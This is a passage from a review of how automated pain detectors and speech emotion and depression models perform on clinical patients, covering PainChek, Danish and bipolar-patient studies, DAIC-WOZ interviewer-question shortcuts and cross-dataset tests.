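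The conditions were much easier than those in a care home. The participants were cognitively healthy and 71.8 years old on average, more than ten years younger than the Regina residents with dementia. The test shows that the system can process a face and raise an alarm in real time, but it gives little evidence of how often the alarm would be right for someone with severe dementia.

Two of the results still matter for care homes. First, the same score from the human coders corresponded to different system scores in different people, so a single threshold would cause too many alarms for some residents and too few for others. Comparing each face with itself at rest evidently doesn't remove all the differences between people. Second, the participants' continuous ratings of their own pain during the tasks were only weakly related to the system's scores, which fits the shoulder patients' results.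 The coders' scores were also only weakly related to these ratings, so better software for measuring the index would not fix the problem.

The system also worked better for women, although men and women had similar average pain scores. Women make up 74 of the 95 people in the coded Regina videos, so more recordings of men might help.

According to *SynPain*, the group was evaluating the detector in four Saskatchewan nursing homes in 2025. The group does not appear to have published results from these homes yet. Those results would be the first from the setting the detector was designed for, and the number of false alarms per resident per day would be among the most useful figures.

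### PainChek and the carer's checklist

PainChek began at Curtin University in Western Australia as ePAT. A trial registration, ANZCTR's *Efficacy, feasibility and usability of a facial recognition technology integrated mobile app* (2016), describes how it works. A carer films the resident's face for ten seconds, and the app looks for signs of pain. The carer then answers yes-or-no questions about other signs, and the app calculates a score.

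Carers report most of the signs that PainChek uses to assess pain. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor*, a study of more than two million PainChek assessments, lists 42 signs. The software detects nine, all facial movements, and the carer reports the other 33, which concern the resident's voice, movement, behaviour, activities and body. Brett and Severn, in a scan for Canada's health-technology agency, also describe the facial analysis as automating part of the assessment.

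This design avoids several of the Canadian detector's problems. The carer can hold the phone in front of the face, so head position matters less. If the software misses three facial signs, a groan or a guarded hip can still raise the score. But PainChek can't detect pain when no carer is there, whereas the Canadian detector was built to monitor continuously.

The review *Digital Approaches to Pain Assessment Across Older Adults* reports that, in a study by PainChek's developers, its scores correlated strongly (0.882) with the Abbey Pain Scale, an established scale that staff fill in after observing a resident. *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* also found good reliability and validity in people with dementia on hospital wards.

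In the US study, *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025), two people assessed each of 103 nursing-home residents, one using PainChek and the other the Abbey scale. Neither knew the other's result, so one person's opinion could not determine both scores. Their results agreed in 92.7% of cases of no pain, 69.1% of mild pain, 75% of moderate pain and 83.3% of severe pain. Mild pain was again the hardest to identify. Both tools rely on an observer, though, so a resident who shows little sign of pain could get a low score on both.

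These figures come from a conference abstract, and two of its five authors, Kreshnik Hoti and Jeff Hughes, work for PainChek. In its own account, PainChek gives the number of residents as 105 and promises a full journal paper in 2026, which does not seem to have appeared by early December. Hoti and Hughes also co-wrote the app's technical description, *A Technical Note on the PainChek™ System* (Atee, Hoti and Hughes, 2018). Blinding the assessors was a good safeguard, but a study run without the company would be more convincing.

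The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) classified PainChek Adult as a Class II prescription device in October 2025, through its De Novo route for new types of device. In the description reproduced in Innolitics' *SGB · Pain Assessment Software In Non-Communicative Adults*, the agency limits the app to helping professionals assess non-verbal nursing-home residents with moderate to severe dementia, and states that it is not a stand-alone diagnostic tool. The authorisation therefore covers the combined score when used by a trained person, and a company selling a camera that detects pain from faces alone could not cite it as a precedent for accuracy.

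The agreement figures all concern the total score, so they don't show whether the facial analysis works. Suppose, for illustration, that the carer's 33 answers alone had a correlation of 0.92 with the Abbey scale, and that the nine facial results were random, with a tenth of the variance of the carer's part. The total would still have a correlation of 0.92 / √1.1, or 0.88, about the same as the published figure. A high correlation for the total therefore can't rule out that PainChek's facial results are random, though this example isn't evidence that they are.

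*Faces of Pain in Dementia* comes closer to testing whether facial movements indicate pain. It used PainChek assessments from everyday care and found that particular facial movements were associated with the presence and intensity of pain. But if the pain score included the nine facial signs, some association was inevitable. Outsiders can't easily check this because they need the company's approval to use the data and aren't allowed to use it for product development.

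No published study seems to have compared how the app and trained coders score the nine facial signs in people with dementia. PainChek could do this with a few hundred of its ten-second videos, if residents' families agreed to the recording. The company could also run a simpler check that needs no video, by recalculating the US scores without the nine facial signs and seeing whether agreement with the Abbey scale falls.

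## Acted-emotion models and patients with mood disorders

Emotion models can mislabel people with Parkinson's disease as sad because their voices are flat and quiet. A person with depression who speaks that way may well be sad, so mood disorders are a favourable test for models trained on other people. Studies of these disorders provide the best evidence so far that such training can carry over to patients.

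### An emotion model tested on Danish patients

*A Generalizable Speech Emotion Recognition Model Reveals Depression and Remission* (Hansen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a model trained on three public collections of emotional speech to distinguish happy voices from sad ones. The collections were in German and English, according to *Speech analysis and speech emotion recognition in mental disease*, a review by Lombardo, Esposito and colleagues. The speech was probably acted, as it is in most public collections with such labels.

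The researchers then ran the model on recorded clinical interviews in Danish with 40 patients in a first episode of major depression and 42 healthy people. They recorded 25 of the patients again when they were in remission. The model's training data included no patients and no Danish speech.

The model separated depressed patients from healthy people with an AUROC of 0.71, where guessing gives 0.50. The groups were small, but the 95% interval, estimated with a standard formula, is roughly 0.60 to 0.82, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

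But it is too weak for screening. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that finds 65% of depressed people will also wrongly flag 35% of people without depression. In a group of 1,000 people of whom 100 are depressed, it would correctly flag 65 and wrongly flag 315, so 17% of those flagged would be depressed.

The comparison with remission is more impressive. Lombardo and colleagues give the model's estimates of how likely each group was to sound sad:

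| Group | Probability of sounding sad | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Patients while depressed | 0.70 | 0.38–0.90 |
| Patients in remission | 0.25 | 0.07–0.58 |
| Healthy people, first visit | 0.23 | 0.10–0.47 |
| Healthy people, second visit | 0.22 | 0.07–0.58 |

Accent, age and the natural pitch of a voice can't explain the drop from 0.70 to 0.25, because they hardly change between visits. Getting used to the interview probably doesn't explain it either, since the healthy people's scores stayed the same. However, the team had no second recordings of patients who remained depressed, so it can't tell whether recovery or something else about treatment, such as medication, changed the patients' voices. The intervals are also wide enough that recovered patients may still differ from healthy people.

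Background noise strongly affected the predictions. Hansen and colleagues ran the model on the raw recordings, on versions with the noise removed and on versions with the speakers separated. They concluded that clinics would need a controlled recording environment and consistent processing. If a clinic moved its interviews to a noisier room, its patients' scores could change even if their moods had not.

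### Separating groups and recognising a momentary emotion

The model's predictions were stable throughout the interview, so 20 to 30 seconds of speech might be enough to assess someone. That is convenient for screening but strange for a model that recognises emotion, because people who talk at length about their lives and illness are unlikely to feel equally sad the whole time. The stable predictions suggest that the model was detecting a lasting quality of the voice, or possibly of the recording.

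Suppose a patient's sadness at three points in an interview is 8, 3 and 6 out of 10, and a healthy person's is 2, 5 and 1. A model that always outputs 0.7 for the patient and 0.2 for the healthy person separates the two perfectly. But its output doesn't change when the patient feels worse, and it ranks the two people wrongly at the second point, when the healthy person is sadder. Across a whole study, such a model could have an excellent AUROC and still be useless to a therapist who wants to know which topic upset a patient.

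Hansen and colleagues compared the model's output with diagnoses, which don't change from minute to minute, so their results can't show whether the model tracks a patient's feelings during an interview. The model could also choose only between happy and sad, so it had to rate an anxious, irritable or exhausted patient as more or less sad, and "sad" may sometimes have meant only "not happy".

### Slow, flat speech as a rival explanation

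Depression can change a person's voice even when they feel no particular emotion as they speak. *SpeechDx* (2026), a collection of tests for clinical speech software, lists slower speech and flatter pitch among the effects of conditions such as depression. *Multilingual markers of depression in remotely collected speech samples* reports that people with more severe symptoms spoke more slowly and quietly. Actors who play sadness often speak this way too, so a model trained on their speech could separate depressed patients from healthy people from speed and pitch alone.

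The recovery of the patients' voices doesn't rule this out, because their speech may have become faster and livelier as the depression lifted.

A study of other patients offers some evidence against the rival explanation. Gonzalez-Machorro, Reichel and colleagues (2025), in *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis*, used an emotion model trained on podcasts. It rates a voice's valence, its arousal and its dominance (how much in control the speaker sounds). The team trained simple classifiers to predict who scored above a cut-off on a depression questionnaire, using either these three ratings or standard voice measurements. They tested the classifiers on 44 English-speaking interviewees, 13 of whom were above the cut-off:

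| Input | Balanced accuracy, all features | Balanced accuracy, selected features |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion ratings | 73% | 79% |
| 88 standard voice measurements | 54% | 58% |
| 39 other voice measurements | 49% | 51% |

Slow, flat speech does not seem to be the whole explanation. If it were, the standard measurements should have worked about as well as the emotion ratings, since they cover pitch, loudness and timing. Arousal should also have been the most useful of the three emotion ratings, because a slow, flat voice sounds calm, but only valence differed enough between the groups for the team to select it.

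This evidence isn't decisive. In the training data, 64 of the 88 standard measurements also differed clearly between the groups, so they contained useful information that the classifiers didn't use. A classifier with 88 inputs and only 135 people to learn from can easily fit chance patterns, a much smaller risk for one that uses only valence. The valence rating may also partly reflect the words spoken, and depressed interviewees probably had sadder things to talk about.

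A more direct test would be to slow down recordings of healthy people, flatten their pitch, and see whether Hansen and colleagues' model then rates the recordings as sad. If it does, speed and pitch could account for much of the difference between the groups.

Gonzalez-Machorro and colleagues also tested their classifiers on 50 German-speaking people with multiple sclerosis, which can itself slow and roughen speech. They report 74% balanced accuracy with valence alone, but that score seems to cover both these patients and the 44 English speakers. Only four of the 50 were above the depression cut-off, so recall for them alone could only be a multiple of 25%. The reported recall of 76% fits 13 of the 17 depressed people in the combined group.

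The classifier identified all 13 depressed English speakers in the first test. If the team used the same trained classifier in both tests, it missed all four depressed people with multiple sclerosis and correctly classified 37 of the other 46 as not depressed, for a balanced accuracy of 40%. This reconstruction is uncertain, because for one of the other sets of measurements, the scores from the two tests can't both come from a single classifier. The 74% accuracy is no evidence that the method works in people with multiple sclerosis, though four depressed people are also far too few to show that it fails.

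### emotion2vec+ in 217 depression interviews

*Emotional Dynamics in Semi-Clinical Settings* (Hadžić, Ohse and colleagues, 2025) applied the large version of emotion2vec+ to 217 interviews about depression. Psychology students in Göttingen, Germany, conducted the interviews in German, following a set guide. The participants were a convenience sample from the general population, with an average age of 33. On the PHQ-8, an eight-question depression questionnaire, 60 participants scored 10 or more, the usual cut-off for depression.

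The researchers removed the interviewer's voice and cut the rest into 28,486 2.5-second pieces. On average, the model labelled 46% of a person's speech neutral, 16% sad, 8% happy and less than 1% angry.

People above the cut-off had more "sad" speech (p = 0.029) and less "happy" speech (p = 0.043). Neither difference would remain significant after a standard correction for the eight emotion categories tested. The link with sadness is more convincing across the full range of questionnaire scores, with a rank correlation of 0.31.

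The seven emotions and the time each participant spent talking together explained 23.7% of the variation in depression scores. Talking time was the strongest predictor. The paper's regression results show how much the explained share would fall without it:

drop = t² × (1 − R²) / residual degrees of freedom = 5.615² × 0.763 / 208 = 0.116

The emotions alone would therefore have explained only about 12%.

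People with higher depression scores talked for longer. The paper's discussion gives average talking times of 290 seconds for the depressed group and 422 for the others, but these figures are evidently swapped, because only the reverse order fits the overall average of 327 seconds. Hadžić and colleagues suggest that people with symptoms had more to say about them. Talking about symptoms could also explain some of the sadness. Someone describing months of poor sleep may sound sad because of the topic, and might sound much more cheerful when talking about a holiday.

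Nobody had labelled the emotions in these interviews, so the researchers couldn't check whether the pieces the model labelled sad sounded sad to people, let alone whether the speakers felt sad. They relied on published scores for the model, including F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.94 on two German collections of emotional speech. Such scores are weak support for its labels here, because in the Shenzhen clinic emotion2vec+ got fewer utterances right than it would have by labelling every utterance "neutral". Asking several listeners to label a few hundred of the 2.5-second pieces would be an inexpensive way to find out whether it did better in Göttingen.

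### Everyday phone calls by people with bipolar disorder

The University of Michigan's PRIORI project collected emotion labels. It followed people with bipolar disorder, who have episodes of depression and of mania, a state of unusually high energy. *The PRIORI Emotion Dataset* (Khorram, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2018) describes a smartphone app that recorded the participant's side of every phone call. The app collected 52,931 calls from 51 patients and nine healthy people, who took part for 32 weeks on average. A clinician also phoned each participant every week and scored their symptoms of depression and mania.

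For the emotion study, the team chose 12 patients and cut their calls into segments of continuous speech. They left out segments that were noisy, lasted less than three seconds or clearly changed in emotion. Eleven annotators rated the remaining 13,611 segments, about 25 hours of speech, for activation and valence on nine-point scales. Each segment received nearly four ratings on average. The team asked the annotators to judge the sound and ignore the words. Annotators also listened to a few segments from each new speaker before rating any, so that a person who always talks fast and loudly would not automatically count as excited.

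The researchers trained a neural network on some of the patients and tested it on others. Its correlation with the annotators' average ratings was 0.71 for activation and 0.41 for valence. Hansen and colleagues' study has no such scores for single moments. They show that software can follow how excited a patient sounds fairly well, but how positive the patient sounds much less well, and the second probably matters more for noticing sadness. But the network learned from other patients' calls, so its scores don't show how well acted training data would have worked.

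Khorram and colleagues then compared the network's predictions for the weekly assessment calls with the clinician's scores. They measured each person's speech against that person's own average during normal mood. Ten of the 12 patients had manic episodes, and nine of those ten sounded more activated and more positive when manic than when depressed. The tenth showed the opposite pattern.

Patients still differed from one another when each was compared with their own baseline. Two sounded more activated than usual for them even when depressed, one by 0.83 standard deviations. An alarm that treated a drop in activation as a sign of depression would have missed them.

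Within individuals, predicted activation was usually only weakly correlated with the severity of depression. For nine of the 12 patients, the correlation between a segment's predicted activation and the clinician's depression score was between −0.16 and 0.04. Many of these correlations were statistically significant, but even weak correlations easily reach significance with hundreds of segments per person, and the paper's tests seem to treat segments from the same call as independent. Two patients had strong correlations, of −0.57 and −0.80. Averaging predictions over a whole call would probably strengthen the correlation for the others, since one segment is a poor sample of a week's mood.

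The study can't show how well the method would work on a new patient's mood. To predict emotion in the assessment calls, the team averaged 30 versions of the network, about two thirds of which had trained on labelled speech from the same patient. The study also had only 27 manic assessments, so the comparison between mania and depression relies on very few weeks for most patients.

### Daily recordings compared with patients' own reports

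A later PRIORI study used a model trained on podcasts instead of patients' calls, so it is a better test of transfer. *Emotion Recognition in the Real World*, by Mower Provost, Sperry and colleagues, describes an app that records 30 seconds of surrounding sound every 15 minutes. Software picks out the participant's speech, estimates its valence and activation, and deletes the audio. The team recruited 20 people, nearly all with bipolar disorder, and 16 provided enough data. For one week a month, participants also rated their own emotions five times a day.

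The model's daily averages had no correlation with participants' own ratings for valence (0.00) and almost none for activation (−0.10). Mower Provost and colleagues argue that self-reports are the wrong standard, because the model learned from listeners' labels and how someone sounds can differ from how they feel. That is a fair defence, but it also means a clinic shouldn't use the output as a measure of how patients feel. The app deletes the audio to protect privacy, so nobody can check whether the model matched what a listener would hear.

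The team therefore tested the estimates in another way, by checking whether they helped explain clinicians' mood scores. From each week, they calculated ten features of the voice estimates and ten of the self-reports, such as the average and how much it varied. The table shows how closely each set could be fitted to the scores. The last column is an estimate, from the number of scores, of the fit one would expect from ten columns of random numbers:

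| Clinician's score | Voice | Self-reports | Both | Ten random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (68 scores) | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.74 | about 0.39 |
| Mania (77 scores) | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.56 | about 0.36 |

With so few scores, a regression on almost any ten features can produce a modest fit. Random features are expected to explain a share of the variation equal to their number divided by one less than the number of scores. For depression, this gives an expected correlation of about √(10/67), or 0.39, which the voice features barely exceeded. Adding them to the self-reports raised the correlation for depression by 0.12, but adding ten random features would be expected to raise it by about 0.08.

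The voice features fitted participants' daily ratings of their own mood better than chance, with correlations of 0.29 for depression and 0.34 for mania over 605 days. But those days come from a small group, so a few people whose voices and moods both differ from everyone else's could produce these correlations. Predictions for people left out of the fitting had average correlations of 0.56 and 0.61, but they appear to have used self-reports as well as voice, so they don't show how well voice alone predicts mood.

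### Two reviews from 2025

Jordan, Terrisse and colleagues screened 3,648 studies for *Speech Emotion Recognition in Mental Health* and kept 14 that analysed speech from a clinical context and tested it against a diagnosis or symptom score. Eight concerned depression and other mood disorders, three suicide risk and three psychotic disorders. The methods ranged from measuring pauses to using large neural networks, and the studies differed so much in data and scoring that the reviewers could not compare them directly.

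Most of the 14 predicted illness directly from the voice, including some systems trained on depression scores, and few estimated emotions as an intermediate step. Yang and colleagues did, using a classifier trained on eNTERFACE, a general emotion dataset, to estimate the emotions in people's answers after they had watched emotional videos. A second classifier used those estimates to sort people into bipolar disorder, ordinary depression and good health, with 77% accuracy. Because the second classifier was trained on patients, it could succeed even if the emotion estimates were wrong, as long as the errors differed between groups.

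Five of the 14 studies had a high risk of bias in how they chose participants. Three of these had no healthy comparison group, and two used unrepresentative samples. Jordan and colleagues call generalisation to other populations a significant hurdle, but the number of studies that confirmed their results on data from another source isn't given in the review's main text. That number would help a clinic more than the reported typical accuracy of 70% to 80%, which may not hold for the clinic's own patients.

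Lombardo and colleagues conclude from 12 studies that emotions can serve as an intermediate step in detecting mental illness, particularly mood disorders. They say four of the studies used emotion recognition, but by their own descriptions, three of those four classified the illness directly from standard voice measurements, without estimating emotion. Among the 12 studies, the only evidence for emotion as an intermediate step therefore comes from the 40 Danish patients in the fourth, by Hansen and colleagues.

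## Depression benchmarks recorded from volunteers

Detecting depression differs from recognising an emotion, because depression lasts for weeks and affects sleep, appetite and energy as well as mood, but the same researchers and competitions address both. In 2019, the Audio/Visual Emotion Challenge (AVEC), a series of competitions in which teams test software on the same recordings, had one contest on depression and another on emotion across cultures. Kaya, Fedotov and colleagues (2019) entered both contests.

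The volunteers in the depression recordings are not acting, but the recordings have weaknesses in who took part, what the interviewer asked, and how researchers decided who was depressed.

### DAIC-WOZ and its questionnaire labels

Much of the field depends on one family of recordings, which Gratch, Artstein and colleagues (2014) introduced in *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews*. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) cites a review in which 73 of 131 published performance estimates came from these recordings.

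The best-known part, DAIC-WOZ, contains about 50 hours of interviews with 189 people, according to *EviDep* (2026). They were US veterans and members of the public from greater Los Angeles who had agreed to take part in research. Each talked to Ellie, an animated interviewer on a screen. A hidden person controlled Ellie (WOZ stands for "Wizard of Oz") and chose from 191 fixed prompts, including questions about sleep, sympathetic remarks and "uh huh". A later extension, E-DAIC, has 275 interviews, some with a fully automatic Ellie.

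These volunteers are a convenience sample. People who are too depressed to leave the house are unlikely to sign up, and veterans may have other conditions, such as post-traumatic stress disorder, that also affect how they talk.

The reference label is the participant's own PHQ-8 score, with 10 or more again counting as depressed. Pain, illness or a new baby can also raise the score, because the questions cover sleep, appetite and tiredness. A clinician can ask what is causing the symptoms and how much they interfere with the person's life. People may also play down or exaggerate their symptoms.

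Questionnaire scores and diagnoses disagree often enough to affect the benchmark. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* (Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues, 2026) cites pooled studies of the PHQ-9, which adds a question about suicidal thoughts to the PHQ-8. At a cut-off of 10, the PHQ-9 correctly classified 85% of the people whom a diagnostic interview found depressed and 85% of the others. In DAIC-WOZ's training and development sets, 42 of 142 people are labelled "depressed". If the PHQ-8 is equally accurate for these volunteers, an interview would diagnose depression in only about 25 of the 42, and software that reproduced the labels perfectly would be wrong about two in five of the people it flagged.

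Some recent papers describe the task more carefully. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) calls it depression screening and leaves out ten interviews with documented data faults. *The VOICE-DEP study protocol* describes a planned collection of Spanish medical interviews in which patients will have a medical diagnosis and clinicians will rate the severity of their depression.

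### How the interviewer's questions give away the answer

Several teams improved their scores on DAIC-WOZ by giving their models Ellie's words as well as the participant's. They argued that her questions helped the models interpret the answers. In their 2024 paper *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues tested another explanation by training some models on only the participant's words and others on only Ellie's.

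The researchers used two kinds of text model: Longformer, a pretrained language model for long documents, and a graph network, which relies more on individual keywords. The table gives the average of the F1 scores for depressed and non-depressed people on 35 interviews, with the number of errors, derived from the published scores, in brackets. For "both", the researchers counted a person as depressed only if both versions of the model classified them as depressed.

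| Model | Participant's words | Ellie's words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 0.72 (9 errors) | 0.84 (5 errors) | 0.79 (6 errors) |
| Graph network | 0.85 (5 errors) | 0.88 (4 errors) | 0.90 (3 errors) |

The graph network does better with Ellie's words than with the participant's by only one person, so the table is weak evidence that Ellie's words are more informative. It is still surprising that they predict depression at all, since Ellie uses about 190 words in an average interview and they contain no direct information about how the participant talks.

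This is because Ellie's operator reacted to the answers. Ellie might ask someone whether they have ever been diagnosed with depression. If they say no, the interview moves on, but if they say yes, Ellie asks how long ago it was, whether they still go to therapy and, if not, why they stopped. A model that receives only Ellie's words can learn that "do you still go to therapy now" usually follows a "yes".

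Burdisso and colleagues found this pattern in the words the graph network associated with depression. In one interview, the network's prediction relied on only four of Ellie's questions and did not use the one about a diagnosis, which she may ask anyone. Most of the useful questions came after the halfway point. Longformer scored 0.84 when trained on the second half of Ellie's words and 0.60 when trained on the first.

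This shortcut depends on Ellie's script and on how the operator used it. A doctor who asked different questions wouldn't ask the same follow-ups, and a psychiatric clinic might ask every patient about therapy, so the model could flag all of them. The model would also tend to miss people with undiagnosed depression, whom a screening tool most needs to find, because they would answer "no" and get no follow-up questions.

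Removing Ellie's words doesn't fully solve the problem, because participants also mention their diagnoses and therapists. Ishikawa and Duke compared parts of E-DAIC interviews where participants talked a lot about their symptoms with parts of the same interviews where they said little about them. A text model's estimated probability of depression was 0.42 higher on average in the parts with more talk about symptoms, while an audio model's hardly changed. Relying on such talk is reasonable in a screening interview, but a model that does so may be of little use in a consultation about a painful knee, where the patient never mentions symptoms of depression.

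### Repeating the test on more interviews

In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on other data and also reported scores on DAIC-WOZ's separate test set of 47 interviews. The graph network scored 0.62 with Ellie's words and 0.59 with the participant's, but Longformer scored much lower with Ellie's words (0.53) than with the participant's (0.68).

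The shortcut therefore exists, but its benefit on new interviews is uncertain. The graph network had scored 0.88 and 0.85 on the 35 development interviews. Its scores probably fell on new interviews partly because the team had chosen each model's settings by keeping whichever did best on those 35.

The largest effect was on ANDROIDS, an Italian collection of interviews with 64 people whom clinicians had diagnosed with depression and 52 others. Longformer scored 0.98 with the interviewer's words and 0.79 with the participant's, even though the interviewers had been told to say little. Better labels, in this case clinicians' diagnoses, evidently don't prevent this kind of error.

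However, the 0.98 may not come entirely from the interviewer's questions. ANDROIDS has no official transcripts, so the team treated all the audio outside the participant's marked turns as the interviewer's and transcribed it automatically. That audio includes silences, which speech recognisers sometimes transcribe as words. In one E-DAIC transcript made the same way, the interviewer supposedly says "Thanks for watching!" in the middle of an interview. If depressed people pause more, false phrases like this could help a model identify them. Removing the silences before transcription would test this.

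Other studies suggest that published rankings of models are unreliable too. Ishikawa and Duke compared 96 versions of a depression detector on E-DAIC. The version that did best in cross-validation, which tests a model on several groups of people in turn, came 20th on the official test set of 56 people. The version that did best on the official test came 41st in cross-validation. A model that ranks first by a few points may only be the version that best suits those 56 people.

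Models can also learn to recognise individual voices. IEMOCAP's small cast may have allowed this in the voice-agent study. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) varied how many DAIC-WOZ speakers appeared in both the training and test sets while keeping the amount of training data fixed. Accuracy fell sharply for speakers who were not in the training data. Ishikawa and Duke cite a review of 66 studies, of which at least six had the same people in both sets and another 16 didn't describe their methods well enough to tell.

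### From research recordings to hospital patients

An early study, *Cross-corpus depression prediction from speech* (2015), offers some evidence that depression models can work on seriously ill patients. Mitra, Shriberg and colleagues trained models on the German recordings from AVEC's 2014 challenge, where the labels were self-reported scores on the Beck depression scale, according to *The SRI AVEC-2014 Evaluation System* (2014). They then tested the models on conversations between clinicians and patients hospitalized for suicide risk, recorded at admission and at release.

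The two sets of recordings differed in language, setting, speakers and equipment, but some of the models' predictions still correlated with patients' scores on the clinician-rated Hamilton scale (HAM-D) and with whether a recording came from admission or release. As in Hansen and colleagues' study, lasting features of a patient's voice can't explain a change between two recordings of that patient. But a patient about to go home may also have slept better, changed medication or got used to the clinician, any of which could affect their voice.

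Only some of the models succeeded, so a hospital would need to know which ones to trust before using them. Mitra and colleagues tested features describing the sound of the voice, the movements of speech, individual speech sounds, and rhythm and intonation. An analysis of the hospital recordings confirmed that the values of the features used for the transfer changed along with HAM-D scores. The features that worked best differed between reading aloud and spontaneous speech, so a feature chosen using read sentences may not be the best for conversation.

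A newer study, *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression* (Menne, Dörr and colleagues, 2026), used recordings from two German hospitals. All the patients had a clinician's diagnosis of depression. An earlier speech model had separated 44 patients from 52 healthy people in Aachen with an AUROC of 0.93. Menne, Dörr and colleagues trained new models on the Aachen recordings and tested them on 20 patients and 19 healthy people in Oldenburg, where the AUROC was 0.63. Because the Oldenburg group was so small, a standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.45 to 0.81, so the models may have done no better than guessing.

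This drop is striking because the recordings at the two sites were so similar. Everyone spoke German and answered the same recorded request to describe a positive and a negative event, in a quiet room with a tablet on the desk, although the tablets were different. Menne and colleagues had linked small irregularities in pitch and loudness to depression in Aachen. When people talked about a negative event, these irregularities were larger in Aachen's patients than in healthy people, but smaller in Oldenburg's patients. The team attributes the difference to recording conditions. Longer pauses and longer stretches of speech were more consistent signs of depression.

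Equipment is unlikely to be the only cause. The Oldenburg patients were older than the Aachen patients (38 versus 26 years on average) and had milder symptoms (average Beck scores of 16 versus 26). Recording the same people on both tablets would show how much of the difference comes from the equipment.

### Tests across collections in 2025 and 2026

Ishikawa and Duke took two publicly available systems with nearly perfect scores and ran them on other collections without further training. One analyses Chinese text, and the other combines the voice with Italian text. The scores are again averages of the F1 scores for depressed and non-depressed people:

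| Tested on | Chinese text system | Italian voice and text system |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own collection | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| MODMA (Chinese) | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| PDCH (Chinese) | 0.13 to 0.45 | 0.50 |
| E-DAIC (English) | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Both scores of 0.24 on E-DAIC are what a program would get by labelling everyone depressed. Of the 275 participants, 86 have that label, so the F1 would be 2 × 86 / (86 + 275) = 0.48 for the depressed group and 0 for the others, which averages 0.24. The Chinese system seems to have done the opposite on PDCH, a set of consultations with 62 people, and labelled everyone not depressed. Its scores at three different HAM-D cut-offs all fit that pattern.

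The Chinese system's rankings were weak, with an AUROC of 0.67 on MODMA and between 0.42 and 0.56 on PDCH, so a poorly placed threshold doesn't fully explain the failure, and moving it would help little. A difference in language can't explain the failure either, because all three collections are in Chinese. On Chinese interviews, the Italian system's voice model had an AUROC of 0.77 and did better than its text model, as one might expect when the text model had learned from Italian.

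Large language models that read DAIC-WOZ transcripts do much better. *DepressLLM* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.88 on these interviews for a model tuned on personal narratives. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached 0.875 without that tuning, so the narratives added almost nothing. A general model can score well by detecting mentions of a diagnosis, and Ellie's interviews give people many chances to mention one.

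Whether a model seems to work can also depend on the questionnaire used. Wiley and colleagues tested an open voice model from the company Kintsugi, trained on calls from about 35,000 people. Its AUROC was 0.71 on both DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC, although the second result adds little because E-DAIC extends DAIC-WOZ. They also tested it on recordings of 136 pregnant women who had filled in two questionnaires. Its AUROC was 0.51 against the PHQ-8, about the same as guessing, but 0.65 against a modified version of the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale.

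The women and the recordings were the same, so only the labels can explain the difference. Pregnancy affects sleep, appetite and energy, which count towards the PHQ-8, while the Edinburgh scale has more questions about feelings such as sadness. The model's scores were most closely related to the question about crying. But the team had not planned this comparison, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.02 to 0.25, so the finding needs repeating.

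The study also shows how unrepresentative a convenience sample can be. The women came from an online survey panel, and 56% of the main sample scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. Wiley and colleagues put the usual rate of depression during pregnancy at about 21%.

### Calls in routine care

The largest recent test used recordings that were not made for research. In *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (2025), Karlin, Henry and colleagues analysed 2,007 calls in which case managers asked members of a US health plan the PHQ-9 questions. The team cut the questionnaire out of the recordings and transcripts, then used a commercial model to predict the total of the first eight answers from the rest of the call. Its AUROC was 0.83 on the 1,336 calls used to refine it and 0.81 on 671 others, whose questionnaire scores the developers didn't see until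 afterwards.

That small drop is encouraging, but both sets came from the same health plan and the same pool of 46 case managers, so the test doesn't show how the model would do elsewhere. The text part of the model also received the case manager's words. A case manager who has just heard a member report severe symptoms may offer a referral or speak more gently, and cutting out the questionnaire doesn't remove that reaction. Running the model on only the member's words from before the questionnaire would show how much it relies on such reactions.

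Depression is also far more common in these calls than it would be in most services. In the second set, 84% of calls were with mental-health case managers, and 56% of members scored 10 or more. The model could flag 72% of those members while correctly clearing 72% of the others, so about 77% of the members it flagged would have scored 10 or more. If only 10% of members scored that high, the figure would be 22%.

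Karlin and colleagues, several of whom work for Ellipsis Health, which developed the model, report that it performed consistently across age, sex and social circumstances. But their tables give an AUROC of exactly 0.81 for every subgroup of the second set, including one of only 51 people. Identical results are very unlikely, and someone may have copied the overall figure into each column. Another measure of agreement with the questionnaire varied from 0.61 for members in the least socially vulnerable areas to 0.44 for those in the most vulnerable.

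## General methods for closing the gap

Some methods suit only one group of patients. Comparing a face with the same face at rest helps a pain detector, and fine-tuning a voice model on dysarthric speech helps it with dysarthric speakers. Other methods require no knowledge of the illness, so a developer could try them in any clinic. The most obvious is to train on data from people who aren't acting.

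### Training on podcasts

*The MSP-Podcast Corpus*, by Busso, Lotfian and colleagues (2025), describes the final release of a collection that took ten years to build. The collection contains 409 hours of speech by more than 3,641 people, taken from 6,007 podcasts. The team searched for emotional topics such as crime and personal struggles, cut the audio into short turns and used emotion models to pick turns likely to be emotional. At least five people labelled each turn.

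The speech is spontaneous, but the mix of emotions is not natural because the team looked for variety. Using models to choose the turns may also leave out speech in which software tends to miss the emotion, which is the speech a clinic most needs help with.

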